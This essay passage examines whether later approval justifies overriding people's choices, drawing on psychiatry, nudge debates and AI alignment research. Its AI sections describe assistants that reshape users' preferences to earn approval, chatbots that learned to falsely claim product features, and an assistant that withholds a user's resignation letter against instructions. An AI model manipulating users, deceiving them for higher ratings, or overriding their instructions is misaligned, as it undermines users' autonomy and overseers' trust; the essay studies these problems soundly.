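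A former patient who now thinks she needed treatment may similarly remember being unsure about it when in fact she pleaded to leave. If asked whether the admission was right, she might honestly say that it was, and that she hadn't really minded. She would then be approving of something milder than what the hospital did, because she has forgotten that it acted against her choice. Forgetting her complaint would also make it easier for her to give it up.

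Memory can shift the other way too. A patient who grows more hostile to psychiatry over the years may remember refusing firmly when she had hesitated. Researchers can avoid both errors by writing down what people say at the time, as Gardner and Lidz's team did with newly admitted patients. The user's 2 a.m. instruction is also in writing, so no one has to remember how much the user wanted to resign.

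### Gardner's objection and Chwang's reply

The philosopher Peter Gardner thought that distorted memory counted against the whole idea of later consent. He described a nostalgia effect, in which "rose-tinted spectacles" remove the unpleasant parts of the past, and a dismissive effect, in which adults who make light of children's suffering also make light of what they suffered as children. A man who says the cane never did him any harm may be showing both. Either effect would make people more willing to consent to what their parents and teachers did to them.

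Chwang replies that people distort the future in the same ways. Someone can agree to a plan without thinking about its drawbacks, or give too little weight to future pain. We treat uninformed prior consent as defective without dismissing all prior consent, and Chwang thinks we should treat later consent the same way. He sees no reason to believe these errors are more common afterwards. Even if they were, he says, that would only be a reason to limit later consent to cases where they don't occur.

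Some evidence supports him on foresight. In 1997 Terence Mitchell, Leigh Thompson and colleagues studied people before, during and after trips, including a three-week bicycle tour of California. People tended both to expect and to remember a better time than they actually had. But the favourable memory Gardner describes isn't universal. Scharbert and colleagues found that people remembered being both happier and more anxious over the four weeks than they had reported at the time, and that they exaggerated their anxiety more. Some former patients may therefore remember a frightening stay as worse than it was.

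But mistakes before and after an event cancel out only if they go in opposite directions and are the same size. The cyclists' hopes and memories were both too favourable, so someone who asked them before and after the trip would have heard two enthusiastic reports and little about the rain. Mistakes in opposite directions can also differ in size. If a patient expects a hospital stay to be a 9 for unpleasantness, experiences a 6 and remembers a 5, the average of her expectation and memory is 7, which is still a point too high.

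Chwang's reply also works better for consent than for evidence. We respect prior consent partly because people are entitled to make their own decisions, including overoptimistic ones, so a cyclist with unrealistic hopes may still set off. But when we use someone's later approval as evidence that an override was right, it matters only if it is accurate, and showing that other opinions are also inaccurate doesn't make it more reliable. In an override, the person's earlier answer was no, so if both answers are distorted, we need some further reason to prefer the later one.

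### Who controls the ending

The person who overrides a choice often decides how the override ends. A hospital sets the date of discharge, and it can influence how a patient later judges her stay by making the last week much more pleasant than the first, without telling her anything false. Doctors who want a patient to agree to surgery can also influence her, by playing down the risks, but she can still ask questions, get a second opinion and refuse. A patient looking back on a compulsory stay can no longer refuse it.

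Chwang could exclude approval obtained by manipulation, as he excludes consent produced by brainwashing, but a kind final week is hard to count as manipulation because hospitals ought to be kind. That week would improve a patient's memory of her stay whether the staff were trying to help her or trying to be thanked, and either way it would have no bearing on whether doctors should have admitted her.

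The colonoscopy procedure is more troubling because it adds discomfort. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, argues that it is unacceptably paternalistic for doctors to secretly prolong a painful procedure to improve the patient's memory of it. He considers this more than a nudge, because patients who don't know about the extra minutes can't refuse them. Telling patients might weaken the effect, but the colonoscopy trial didn't test this, because its patients didn't know which group they were in.

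Armitage also considers the case for the practice. Patients who remember a procedure as less unpleasant may be more willing to have it again, and screening can catch a cancer early. Doctors could weigh this benefit to the patient against a few minutes of discomfort if the patient agreed. A hospital that prolonged a compulsory stay to send patients home in a better mood would have no comparable excuse if the main result were higher approval ratings.

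### Is the person who remembers a better judge?

Kahneman and colleagues see a dilemma about consent here. Few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to have a better memory of a procedure. Yet patients who had been through both versions would generally choose to repeat the longer one, and we usually give more weight to a choice based on experience. Kahneman and colleagues don't say which preference should count in medicine, but they call the students' choice a mistake and doubt that any student would have kept his hand in the water after 60 seconds if offered a dry towel.

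A person's judgment from memory deserves some weight. A colonoscopy takes half an hour, but a patient may dread the next one for years, and that dread is as real as the pain was. She also knows the result, which she couldn't have known during the procedure. And people can reasonably care about the order in which things happen to them. Someone might prefer an illness that ends in slow improvement to a shorter one that stops at its worst point, because recovering matters to them. The students gave no reason of this kind for wanting another 30 seconds in cold water.

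How much authority she has depends on what we ask her. What she said at the time is better evidence of how much the treatment hurt than what she says now, because her memory leaves out most of the pain's duration. She is better placed now to judge whether it was worth it, because she knows what followed, though only for the outcome she lived through. To judge whether the doctors were right to decide as they did, she needs to know what they knew, and she can't learn that from having gone through the treatment or from remembering it.

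Suppose a patient writes in her diary every evening for a month that she wants to go home, then says a year later that the stay wasn't so bad. The stay may have done her good. But her later remark doesn't show that the diary was wrong about what she wanted at the time, and the hospital still has to justify keeping her there on each of those evenings.

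## What does an AI do when it aims at later approval?

A hospital can win patients' thanks by making the last week of their stay pleasant, but someone has to think of doing that. An AI system can arrive at the same tactic without anyone planning it. If developers train a system on the approval people give it afterwards, training strengthens whatever behavior raised that approval, whether it served people well or only changed how they judged. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out when a system would benefit from changing how people judge.

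### A reward function that depends on the person

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI observes the state of the world, *s*, takes an action, *a*, and receives a number from a reward function, R(s, a). Training favours the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest total reward. When the rewards represent a person's preferences, this method assumes those preferences never change.

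Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. They write the reward function as R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they rate what the AI does. An action can change θ as well as the world, so the same person can rate the same action well today and terribly next month. Before asking which policy is best, we have to decide which state of mind to use when judging it.

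Suppose an interaction lasts H steps, and the person's state of mind goes from θ0 at the start, through θt at step t, to θH at the end. Three possible objectives, slightly simplified, are:

| Objective | Total score, summed over all H steps | Who rates each action |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Σ R_θ0(s_t, a_t) | The person as they were at the start |
| Real-time reward | Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t) | The person as they are at that step |
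| Final reward | Σ R_θH(s_t, a_t) | The person as they are at the end |

The final-reward objective turns the thank-you theory into a training goal. It scores everything the AI did, including what the person protested at the time, by the person's final judgment. A decent reason for this is that people often understand what happened to them better afterwards, but the objective doesn't account for how they came to hold that judgment.

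### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows him the theories, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he keeps his ordinary outlook or returns to it. His ratings depend on which outlook he has:

| | Ordinary Bob's rating | Converted Bob's rating |
|---|---|---|
| The AI shows him conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |
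| The AI does nothing | 10 | −100 |

Ordinary Bob never wants to see this material, even if he someday becomes a believer. Converted Bob always wants to see it, even if he someday stops believing. If Bob starts with his ordinary outlook, the three objectives give these totals:

| | Initial reward | Real-time reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, AI does nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One step, AI shows theories | −100 | −100 | 100 |
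| Three steps, AI does nothing | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Three steps, AI always shows theories | −300 | 100 | 300 |

Under real-time reward, the first exposure gets a reward of −100 because Bob is still his ordinary self when he rates it. Each later exposure gets +100 because he has changed by then. Converting him therefore totals 0 over two steps, less than the 20 for doing nothing. Over three steps it totals 100, compared with 30 for doing nothing, so the reward favors converting him.

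Under final reward, converting Bob raises the AI's reward immediately. The action changes his mind before he rates it, so a single exposure yields a reward of 100, compared with 10 for doing nothing. The AI never has to make up for his initial disgust, because he no longer feels it when he gives his rating.

Bob ends up approving in both cases, mildly if the AI leaves him alone and strongly if it converts him. This is two-way approval, so Howard's comparison of outcomes would not favour either. An AI with the final-reward objective would convert him, because that leads to the stronger approval. Harman's example of the mother of four shows why this is a poor rule, since she would be more glad after the worse choice.

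One could object that the result depends on arbitrary numbers. If ordinary Bob hates the idea so much, perhaps he should rate it at −10,000. Carroll and colleagues reply that converted Bob could then raise his own ratings to match, and the two would keep outbidding each other. The deeper problem is that adding or comparing these ratings assumes that 100 means the same thing in different states of mind. If an AI has made someone easier to please, they may give higher ratings without being better off.

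In another of their examples, a person in an ordinary mood rates inaction at 5 and a certain intervention at 0. The intervention lifts the person's mood, and they then rate inaction at 25 and the intervention at 20. The person prefers inaction in both moods. Yet over three steps, doing nothing throughout earns only 15 under any of the three objectives. The best policy under final reward is to do nothing twice and intervene at the last step, which earns 25 + 25 + 20 = 70 because the person's final mood sets the ratings for all three steps.

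Limiting how far ahead an AI plans doesn't reliably prevent this. It would protect Bob under real-time reward, but not under final reward. Short planning can also create other problems. A misleading headline gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a system that considers only the next click will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason.

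Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. But raters often judge single answers to other people's questions, so RLHF gives little direct reward for changing someone over several months. Scoring a month of an assistant's work by the user's verdict at the end would be closer to final reward.

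### Trusting the first judgment instead

If the final judgment is too easy to influence, the AI could aim at the initial one instead. This works for ordinary Bob, because the AI leaves him alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn what he wants, an AI maximizing initial reward would keep showing him the theories. If he lost interest by chance, its best policy would be to convert him back, whatever he said. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him again every month might not end the lock-in, because the AI has kept him in a state of mind in which he gives the same answer.

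They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's preferences at the start of treatment. If the patient endorses unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot will encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. His later approval might have given the AI reason to resist his choice rather than follow it.

Rewarding an AI according to a person's initial preferences also doesn't stop it from changing people. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him miserable. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into becoming one. He then dislikes the life, but the assistant keeps pushing because it is rewarded only for satisfying his original preference.

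Another option is to ask the person as they would have been without the AI. This rules out the converted Bob as a judge, but it also gives the AI no credit for helping someone reach a better view than they would have reached alone. Nor does it protect Derek, who would have gone on wanting to be a poet if nobody had helped him become one.

We can't choose among these objectives from the ratings alone. Suppose Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energized, she rates the nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Her ratings are the same as Bob's, and the actions change her state of mind in the same way. Many people will think it is acceptable for the trainer to nudge Diana but not for the other AI to convert Bob. No formula that uses only the ratings and how they change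 can give both verdicts. To separate the cases, we have to know something else, such as that exercise is good for Diana or that the theories are false.

### Alice's fast food

Carroll and colleagues open with a less extreme case. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that instruction and order fast food. The assistant has to go against either her earlier instruction or her present one.

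In one version of the story, developers trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learned that people were more satisfied when it soothed their worries about their health than when it kept encouraging them to eat well. It therefore calms Alice down and supports her unhealthy habits. In the end she is truly satisfied and endorses what it did, although she would have found this outcome horrifying at the start.

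On the thank-you theory, this assistant did well. It acted against the choice Alice made when she set out her wishes, but she now approves without reservation. If we say that her approval doesn't count because the assistant produced it, we have to explain why her approval would count if a second assistant had coaxed her into liking vegetables, which might also have taken months of persuasion. The natural answer is that vegetables are better for her, but that fact would support what the second assistant did even if she never thanked it.

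How the assistant soothed her also matters. If it told her that her test results were nothing to worry about, her contentment rests on a false belief. But it might have said nothing false and instead changed the subject whenever she worried, until she stopped caring about the risk. She would then be content even though she knew the facts.

In the resignation letter case, an assistant trained on the user's verdict at the end of the week could similarly hold the letter and write a warm message about the value of sleeping on things, or send it and congratulate the user on a brave decision. If the user would accept either account, training gives the assistant little reason to find out whether resigning was a good idea, and more reason to learn which message people like best.

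### A test that every state of mind must pass

Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious test. A policy passes only if every state of mind the person could reach rates it at least as highly as inaction:

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every reachable θ.

EU_θ is the total reward expected from the policy, rated throughout from state of mind θ. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that no other beats. One policy beats another if it is better from at least one state of mind and at least as good from all the rest.

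The test permits some influence. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the AI can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. Taylor as a future cook and Taylor as a future teacher would disagree about which career is better, but both would agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst. The test therefore permits the AI to encourage either career, but it doesn't determine which.

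With Bob, only inaction passes, because ordinary Bob rates three exposures at −300 and inaction at 30. Converted Bob would hate inaction as much as ordinary Bob hates the exposures, but he can't veto it, since inaction is the standard of comparison and always passes. Diana has the same ratings, so her trainer has to leave her on the couch. In general, the AI is allowed to do less when a person's ratings differ more between their possible states of mind.

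The test would usually rule out an override, because the person whose choice the AI goes against has just asked for something else and would veto the act. Even the man about to cross Mill's unsafe bridge might veto being held back, since he thinks the bridge is sound. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count a change of belief alone as a change in what someone wants, but they doubt that current methods can reliably separate the two.

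The test resembles a condition the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed for nudges, which are attempts to steer choices without forbidding anything. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had suggested that a nudge is legitimate if people are better off by their own later judgment. Pettigrew objected that the nudge might have manipulated that judgment, and required people to agree both before and after. This handles Bob's case, but later approval can then no longer justify an act the person opposed at the time, which was its appeal.

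Inaction is also hard to define. When the assistant held the resignation letter, it did nothing, so on one reading it passed automatically. But Carroll and colleagues want an AI to improve on a world in which it doesn't exist, and in that world the user would probably have sent the letter by hand. By that standard, holding the letter was an intervention, and the user at 2 a.m. would have vetoed it.

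### Endorsement as one condition among five

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think this test leads too often to inaction. They regard influence on people's preferences as unavoidable and sometimes good, and want to govern it instead. Their AI tries to improve a person's well-being, which it can only estimate, and it may use only policies that meet five conditions:

- **Inner coherence.** The AI doesn't cause too much conflict between the person's immediate wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments and values.
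- **Reflective endorsement.** At the end, the person isn't too dissatisfied with how things went. Dissatisfaction is high if they would have preferred some change that was readily available.
- **Bounded influence.** The AI doesn't move the person's preferences too far or too fast, compared with how they would have developed under a baseline policy.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The AI doesn't increase factual error in the beliefs on which the person's preferences depend.
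- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the AI is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Endorsement is a minimum requirement here rather than the goal. Once dissatisfaction falls below the permitted level, the AI gains nothing from extra gratitude, so it has no reason to turn a contented user into a devoted one. It still has a reason to get a dissatisfied user past the minimum, and the easiest way may be to change what the user thinks. Kanwal and Tran judge endorsement by the person's final state of mind, so converted Bob and contented Alice would both meet this condition. The bounded influence and epistemic integrity conditions are therefore needed to exclude them.

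### Do the limits break the circle?

Bounded influence partly achieves this. At each step, Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between a person's expected preferences under the AI's policy and under the baseline. They limit both this distance and its total over time. If the distance between Bob's two outlooks exceeds the limit, the AI may not convert him. The person who judges the AI at the end must therefore have preferences fairly close to those they would have had anyway.

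A small change in someone's views can reverse whether they approve of a choice. Someone almost indifferent between staying in a job and leaving it needs only a slight push to approve of either, and the choice experiments suggest that simply having decided may be enough. Any limit on an assistant's influence that still lets it teach people something would probably also let it tip many close judgments in its own favour.

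The measure also compares averages, so an AI could pass even if it was certain to change a person greatly. If it was equally likely to make the person much more or much less religious, the average could stay the same. Developers could fix this by comparing the whole range of possible outcomes.

The choice of baseline is harder to fix. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention for some purposes and a human tutor for education, and they concede that a baseline without intervention is inadequate if the person's preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. Someone has to decide which changes are healthy before the AI can use the limit to avoid the others. An override also changes people through its consequences, even without persuasion. Suppose the baseline is an assistant that sends the resignation letter, and the AI holds it instead. A year later, the user who kept the job may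 have different ambitions and friends than if they had resigned. All of that would count as the AI's influence, and the limit might forbid holding the letter because so much depended on it.

Epistemic integrity rules out the assistant that misleads Alice about her test results, but not the one that gradually distracts her from her worries, since she makes no factual mistake. Kanwal and Tran deliberately limit the condition to factual error and leave out moral disagreement. Rawls's two converts could therefore exchange religions without violating it, as long as the process left their factual beliefs as accurate as before. Whether an assistant meets the condition also depends on which beliefs developers track. An assistant that mentions only the good points of staying in a job needn't say anything false, but it may leave the user with a less accurate idea of how staying compares with leaving.

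Together the two conditions would stop the crudest ways of producing approval, but they don't affect two-way approval that arises without manipulation. A well-informed user whose preferences the assistant has hardly influenced may still be content whether the assistant sends the letter or holds it. The fifth condition gives better guidance here. Holding the letter left the user free to send it at eight o'clock, while sending it would have been hard to undo. That reason for holding it was available at 2 a.m. and didn't depend on later approval.

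Kanwal and Tran's proposal is so far a list of what a developer would need to settle: the distance measures, the limits and the baseline. They report no experiments.

### Waiting until the results are in

Later judgments have one clear advantage over immediate ones, since people know more by then about what happened. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested in *RLHS* whether training can use this advantage. Someone who rates advice as soon as they get it has to predict how it will turn out, so the adviser can raise the rating by making them too optimistic. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for a rating.

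The simulation comes from a model of the world that doesn't take the adviser's claims as input. If a chatbot falsely tells a customer that a television has 8K resolution, the simulated customer buys it and finds out that it doesn't. The simulation may contain mistakes, but the chatbot gains nothing by lying because it can't make those mistakes more favourable that way.

In the main experiment, a chatbot advised customers choosing among three products, using a table of features that the customers could not see. Liang and colleagues scored each customer's result as −1 for buying a product that failed to meet the customer's requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. A larger language model played the customers and supplied the ratings for training. With immediate ratings, the chatbot's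 satisfaction scores rose during training while the customers' results got worse, eventually falling below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and results improved together.

They then tested the trained chatbots with 200 people, who rated the service after deciding whether to buy and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could also return the product, and the study used returns to measure regret.

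| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual result for the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could barely tell the two chatbots apart until they saw the results. This is good evidence that a later judgment can be much more accurate than an immediate one when an adviser might have misled people about facts they would soon discover. The chatbots used small models that are now well behind the best, but the incentive to make customers too optimistic doesn't depend on a model's size.

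The experiment is less informative about overrides because the researchers set the participants' requirements and kept them the same. Nobody could decide after the purchase that 8K resolution had never mattered. Liang and colleagues' mathematical model also treats the user's preferences as fixed and lets the AI influence only the user's predictions. Carroll and colleagues worry about the opposite case, in which the person sees the outcome correctly but has come to want something else. A simulation could show a relaxed Alice eating fast food a year from now, but it wouldn't settle whether the developers should ask for the opinion of Alice today or of the Alice in the simulation.

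Participants also judged a product they had never used and could still return. The poster and photography experiments suggest that people accept an outcome more easily when they can't reverse it. Hindsight ratings collected a year after an irreversible override would reflect more of this adjustment, as well as more knowledge of how things turned out.

Simulation could still help in ways that waiting can't. A developer can run the same decision many times, so that one lucky result doesn't make a reckless act look wise. The developer can also simulate both holding the letter and sending it, while the real user lives through only one. If the simulated user is content in both cases, the developer at least learns that contentment can't show which choice was better.

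### What developers ask of their models

Two leading developers have published standards that bear on this. In January 2026, Anthropic released a constitution describing how its Claude models should think and behave. In it, Anthropic says it matters whether users would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on Claude, and warns against serving people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, Anthropic considers that a sign that something has gone wrong.

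OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 editions, gives more weight to what the user decides now. If a conversation seems to be going against the user's broader goals, the assistant should say so briefly and respectfully, then respect the user's decision once the user has understood the concern. In the resignation case, that would mean asking at 2 a.m. whether the user wanted to wait until morning, and sending the letter if the answer was no. The rule is less helpful if the user has already gone to bed and can't be asked.

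Endorsement on reflection is a hypothetical standard, so an assistant that talked a user into being grateful might still fail it, depending on what reflection involves. If reflection means only that Alice thinks calmly about her life after a year of reassurance, she may endorse everything. The rule about disclosure is more useful against that kind of influence, because it applies to the method while the assistant is using it and doesn't depend on her later opinion.

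A written standard also competes with other influences on the model. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that developers now generate some training data from such standards, but that human feedback still plays a central part. Most of that feedback records what people prefer in the short term.

### Ratings and regrets in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom were at Anthropic, looked for signs of harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, using software that summarizes conversations without showing them to researchers. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Someone can be disempowered in this sense and still be happy, so Alice's case can count as a failure under this definition,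 though not under the final-reward objective.

The researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment because they usually couldn't see what users did next. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which a conversation could seriously distort someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In some severe cases, the assistant confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it called a partner "toxic" or wrote romantic messages word for word, which users seemed to send unchanged. Cases were more frequent in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

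In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people prefer and supplies the reward in training. Its developers had trained it to give high scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. A company that trained an AI only on such ratings and scores could make these conversations more common without meaning to.

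Some users later regretted sending messages that the assistant had drafted. They came back and said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition." Their regret was similar to that of the customers who found out that the television didn't have 8K resolution. An immediate rating would not have recorded this regret, but a later one might have.

However, we can't directly compare the ratings with the regrets, because they may come from different people and users choose whether to leave feedback. Regret appears in the records only if someone returns and mentions it, so we can't tell what proportion of those who gave a thumbs-up were sorry afterwards. Sharma and colleagues, who don't regard deference as harmful in itself, also suggest that some people may give high ratings simply because they want to defer to someone else. And these users had mostly asked for what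 they got, so the study shows how an assistant can affect people's judgment, but not how they react when it refuses an instruction.

People are also least likely to regret the influence that worked best on them. The study found users who had adopted conspiracy theories that the assistant supported and had then acted on them. If a company asked everyone for a second rating a month later, it would probably find more of the people who wished they had written their own messages. But someone who still believed the conspiracy theory would have no reason to change a thumbs-up.

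## When is later approval evidence that an override was right?

Thanks after an override are evidence that it was right only if people are more likely to give thanks after a good override than after a bad one. The larger that difference, the stronger the evidence.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the exact amount. Start with the odds that the override was good before the person gave an opinion. Multiply them by how many times likelier approval is after a good override than after a bad one. The result is the odds that the override was good, now that the person has approved. In symbols, with G for a good override, B for a bad one and A for approval:

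P(G | A) / P(B | A) = [P(G) / P(B)] × [P(A | G) / P(A | B)]

The vertical bar means "given", so P(A | B) is the probability that someone approves given that the override was bad. "Good" has to mean something other than "approved of", for example that the overrider had sufficient reason at the time. Anyone who thinks approval itself makes an override permissible can't use the rule this way, because on their view there is nothing further for approval to be evidence of.

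Suppose an assistant has overridden 200 people's choices, and half of the overrides were good. If 80% of people thank it after a good override and 60% after a bad one, it receives 80 thank-yous for good overrides and 60 for bad ones. A thank-you raises the probability that an override was good from 50% to only 57% (80 out of 140). The other 60 people complain, 20 about good overrides and 40 about bad ones, so a complaint lowers the probability to 33%.

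If only 20% of people approve after a bad override, a thank-you raises the probability that the override was right from 50% to 80%, and a complaint lowers it to 20%. This case may differ from the first only in how much people have rationalized. Suppose 80% of people would approve of a good override and 20% of a bad one if nothing distorted their opinions. If finality, fading memory and new attachments then lead half of those who would have complained about a bad override to approve of it, approval of bad overrides rises to 60%, as in the first case. A thank-you now adds 7 percentage points instead of 30, while a complaint still takes away 17.

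The same pressures might also lead half of those who would have complained about a good override to approve of it instead. Approval would then be 90% after good overrides and 60% after bad ones.

| Approval after good and bad overrides | Chance it was good, after a thank-you | Chance it was good, after a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 80% and 60% | 57% | 33% |
| 90% and 60% | 60% | 20% |

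In the last row, a complaint is still as strong evidence as it was before anyone rationalized, because rationalization made complaints rarer by the same proportion in both groups, but thanks have lost most of their value as evidence. When approval is inflated, we therefore learn more from the people who still disapprove than from those who approve.

Disapproval is informative mainly when it lasts. Nearly everyone complains in the first hour after an override, including people it saved from disaster, so an early complaint is weak evidence that the override was wrong. Someone who still objects years later has had time to make peace with the outcome and hasn't. Dax Cowart, the burn patient, was glad to be alive and had good reason to forgive his doctors, which makes his lifelong objection hard to dismiss. But some people would keep complaining whether or not the override was right, perhaps because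 they are still ill or dislike the person who overrode them, and their complaints are no more informative than automatic thanks.

The strength of approval as evidence also depends on how often the overrides were good in the first place. If only one in five of the assistant's overrides were good, and 80% of the people it rightly overrode later approved, compared with 60% of those it wrongly overrode, three-quarters of its thank-yous would come from people it had wrongly overridden. Repeated thanks from the same person don't count as independent evidence, since whatever inflated the first will usually have inflated the second.

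We can't work out from an overall approval rate how many overrides were good unless we know how often people approve of bad ones. Suppose 80% of European psychiatric patients approve of good admissions. Their overall approval rate of 62.6% would then mean that about 13% of the admissions were good if 60% of patients approve of bad ones, and about 71% if only 20% do. Howard argues that the burden is on whoever decides for another person to show that the person's future gladness is evidence of some further fact that supports the decision. In terms of Bayes' rule, the overrider has to give a reason to believe that P(A | B), the probability that someone approves of an override given that it was bad, is low.

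### Sunstein and Sugden on "as judged by themselves"

Behavioural economists have argued about a similar problem with nudges, such as reminders or changes to what happens if people do nothing. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein recommended using them to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". A nudge need not override anyone's choice, but this standard also relies on the judgment of people the nudge may have changed.

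Sugden (2016) distinguishes two meanings of the phrase in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* In one, people's own judgment means what they would choose with full information, unlimited reasoning ability and complete self-control. Sugden thinks this lets planners present their own opinions as other people's. He imagines Bill, who has eaten fatty food for years and believes his diet is sensible. An expert may be right that Bill is mistaken, but can't claim that Bill himself wants to be nudged towards salad.

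On the other meaning, people already admit that they are failing to do what they want. Thaler once saw his dinner guests devouring a bowl of cashews. He took the bowl to the kitchen, and they thanked him at once. Sugden accepts those thanks as a sign that the guests wanted to stop even while they were eating. Some of the thanks may have been politeness, but the guests would probably have been less grateful if Thaler had removed something they were happy to be eating. Sugden doubts that many of the nudges in the book are like this.

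Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replied that such cases are common, and so are cases in which a nudge helps people reach a clear goal they already have. For example, Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, so he is glad when his doctor texts him reminders. Jonathan's case is harder. He liked talking on the phone while driving until vivid warnings put him off, and now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. He approves of the warnings now but would not have asked for them beforehand, so we have to decide which of his judgments to use.

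In Sunstein's hardest cases, the person would approve of either intervention. Mary prefers whichever health plan her employer enrols her in, whether it is cheap with limited coverage or expensive with broad coverage. Thomas, who is unsure about a risky operation, has it if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, and refuses if the doctor stresses what he could lose by going ahead. Sunstein expects them to be happy and possibly grateful either way. He concludes that we can't use their approval to decide which plan or advice to give, and that we need to investigate their welfare directly or find out what informed people choose when nobody sets a default.

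He adds that the standard still rules out some nudges. If a cafeteria moves the salad to the front and a customer starts eating it but dislikes it, the nudge has failed. Her dislike would count against the nudge even though her approval couldn't show that it was better than the alternative, which is the same asymmetry as in the table.

In *Better off, as judged by themselves*, a reply to Sunstein's paper of the same title, Sugden (2017) objected that Sunstein treats people's opinions as settled once the nudge is over. Thomas agrees to the operation while thinking about it as his doctor described it. Shortly before surgery, he might read a website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. If his judgment depends on how someone presents the options, we can't use it to decide how to present them.

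Sugden's objection makes it less decisive whether we rely on Thomas's judgment before or after the fact, because he could reach several different judgments afterwards, depending on what he has just been reading. If he is surveyed only once, in the doctor's own terms, the survey will record just one of them. Sunstein's proposal to look at welfare directly avoids this problem if the answer depends on facts such as whether Thomas can walk without pain. It helps less if he must weigh pain against a shorter life, because that judgment may also depend on how the options are presented.

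Some real people are like Mary. Michaelsen, Johansson and Hedesström (2024), in *Experiencing default nudges*, randomly varied the default option in a series of experiments. In the first, participants imagined moving into an apartment and chose between green and standard versions of ten appliances, with each green one adding slightly to the rent. Participants who had to opt out of the green versions chose an average of 6.75 green appliances, compared with 3.38 among those who had to opt in. The two groups were about equally satisfied with their choices (8.13 and 7.72 out of 9, a difference that could be due to chance). Nobody had to live with the appliances or pay the rent, but the default affected what people chose much more clearly than how satisfied they were.

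For larger decisions, Sunstein has since come closer to treating this as a general limit. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue that the standard gives no unique answer for experiences that transform a person's life, because people might be happy with either choice. They think measures of welfare might settle such cases, but they see a serious difficulty in comparing lives that are good in different ways.

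### What a fair test needs

To find out whether later thanks distinguish good overrides from bad ones, researchers first need a comparison group of people who would have been overridden but were left alone. Ideally, researchers should assign people to the two groups at random. Otherwise, the people left alone may have been less ill or less upset to begin with, and that, rather than the override, may explain a difference in later opinions.

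Researchers should also ask about the outcome and the decision separately. "Do you prefer that things turned out as they did?" measures gladness. "Given what was known at the time, was it right to go against your choice?" measures endorsement, although people will still find it hard to ignore how things turned out. The comparison group should get matching questions about the decision to leave them alone. Sugden's point about Thomas suggests that researchers could also remind everyone of the arguments for and against the override, with half of each group hearing the arguments for it first and the other half hearing the arguments against it first. If the order changes many answers, those people's approval was never very firm.

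Someone other than the overrider should ask these questions, because the person overridden may fear the overrider or want to please them. The overrider shouldn't choose the date either. A hospital that surveyed each patient on the best day of their recovery would get more approval than one that surveyed everyone at three months. Asking on several dates fixed in advance would also show whether complaints persist.

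Finally, researchers have to count the people who don't answer and work out how much their views could change the result. In a study of an assistant, those people will include users who were angry enough to delete their accounts.

### Testing an assistant that holds messages

A company could run such a test on an assistant that delays messages. Users would agree to join a study in which the assistant might hold some of their messages until morning. Whenever the assistant was about to hold a message, a random draw would decide whether it held the message or sent it as instructed. This is easier to defend than committing psychiatric patients at random, because everyone in the comparison group gets what they asked for. An outside research team would question both groups after a week, three months and a year.

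Suppose everyone answers, and 80% of the users whose messages the assistant held prefer that it held them, while 70% of those whose messages it sent prefer that it sent them. If the company published only the first number, the assistant would look like a success.

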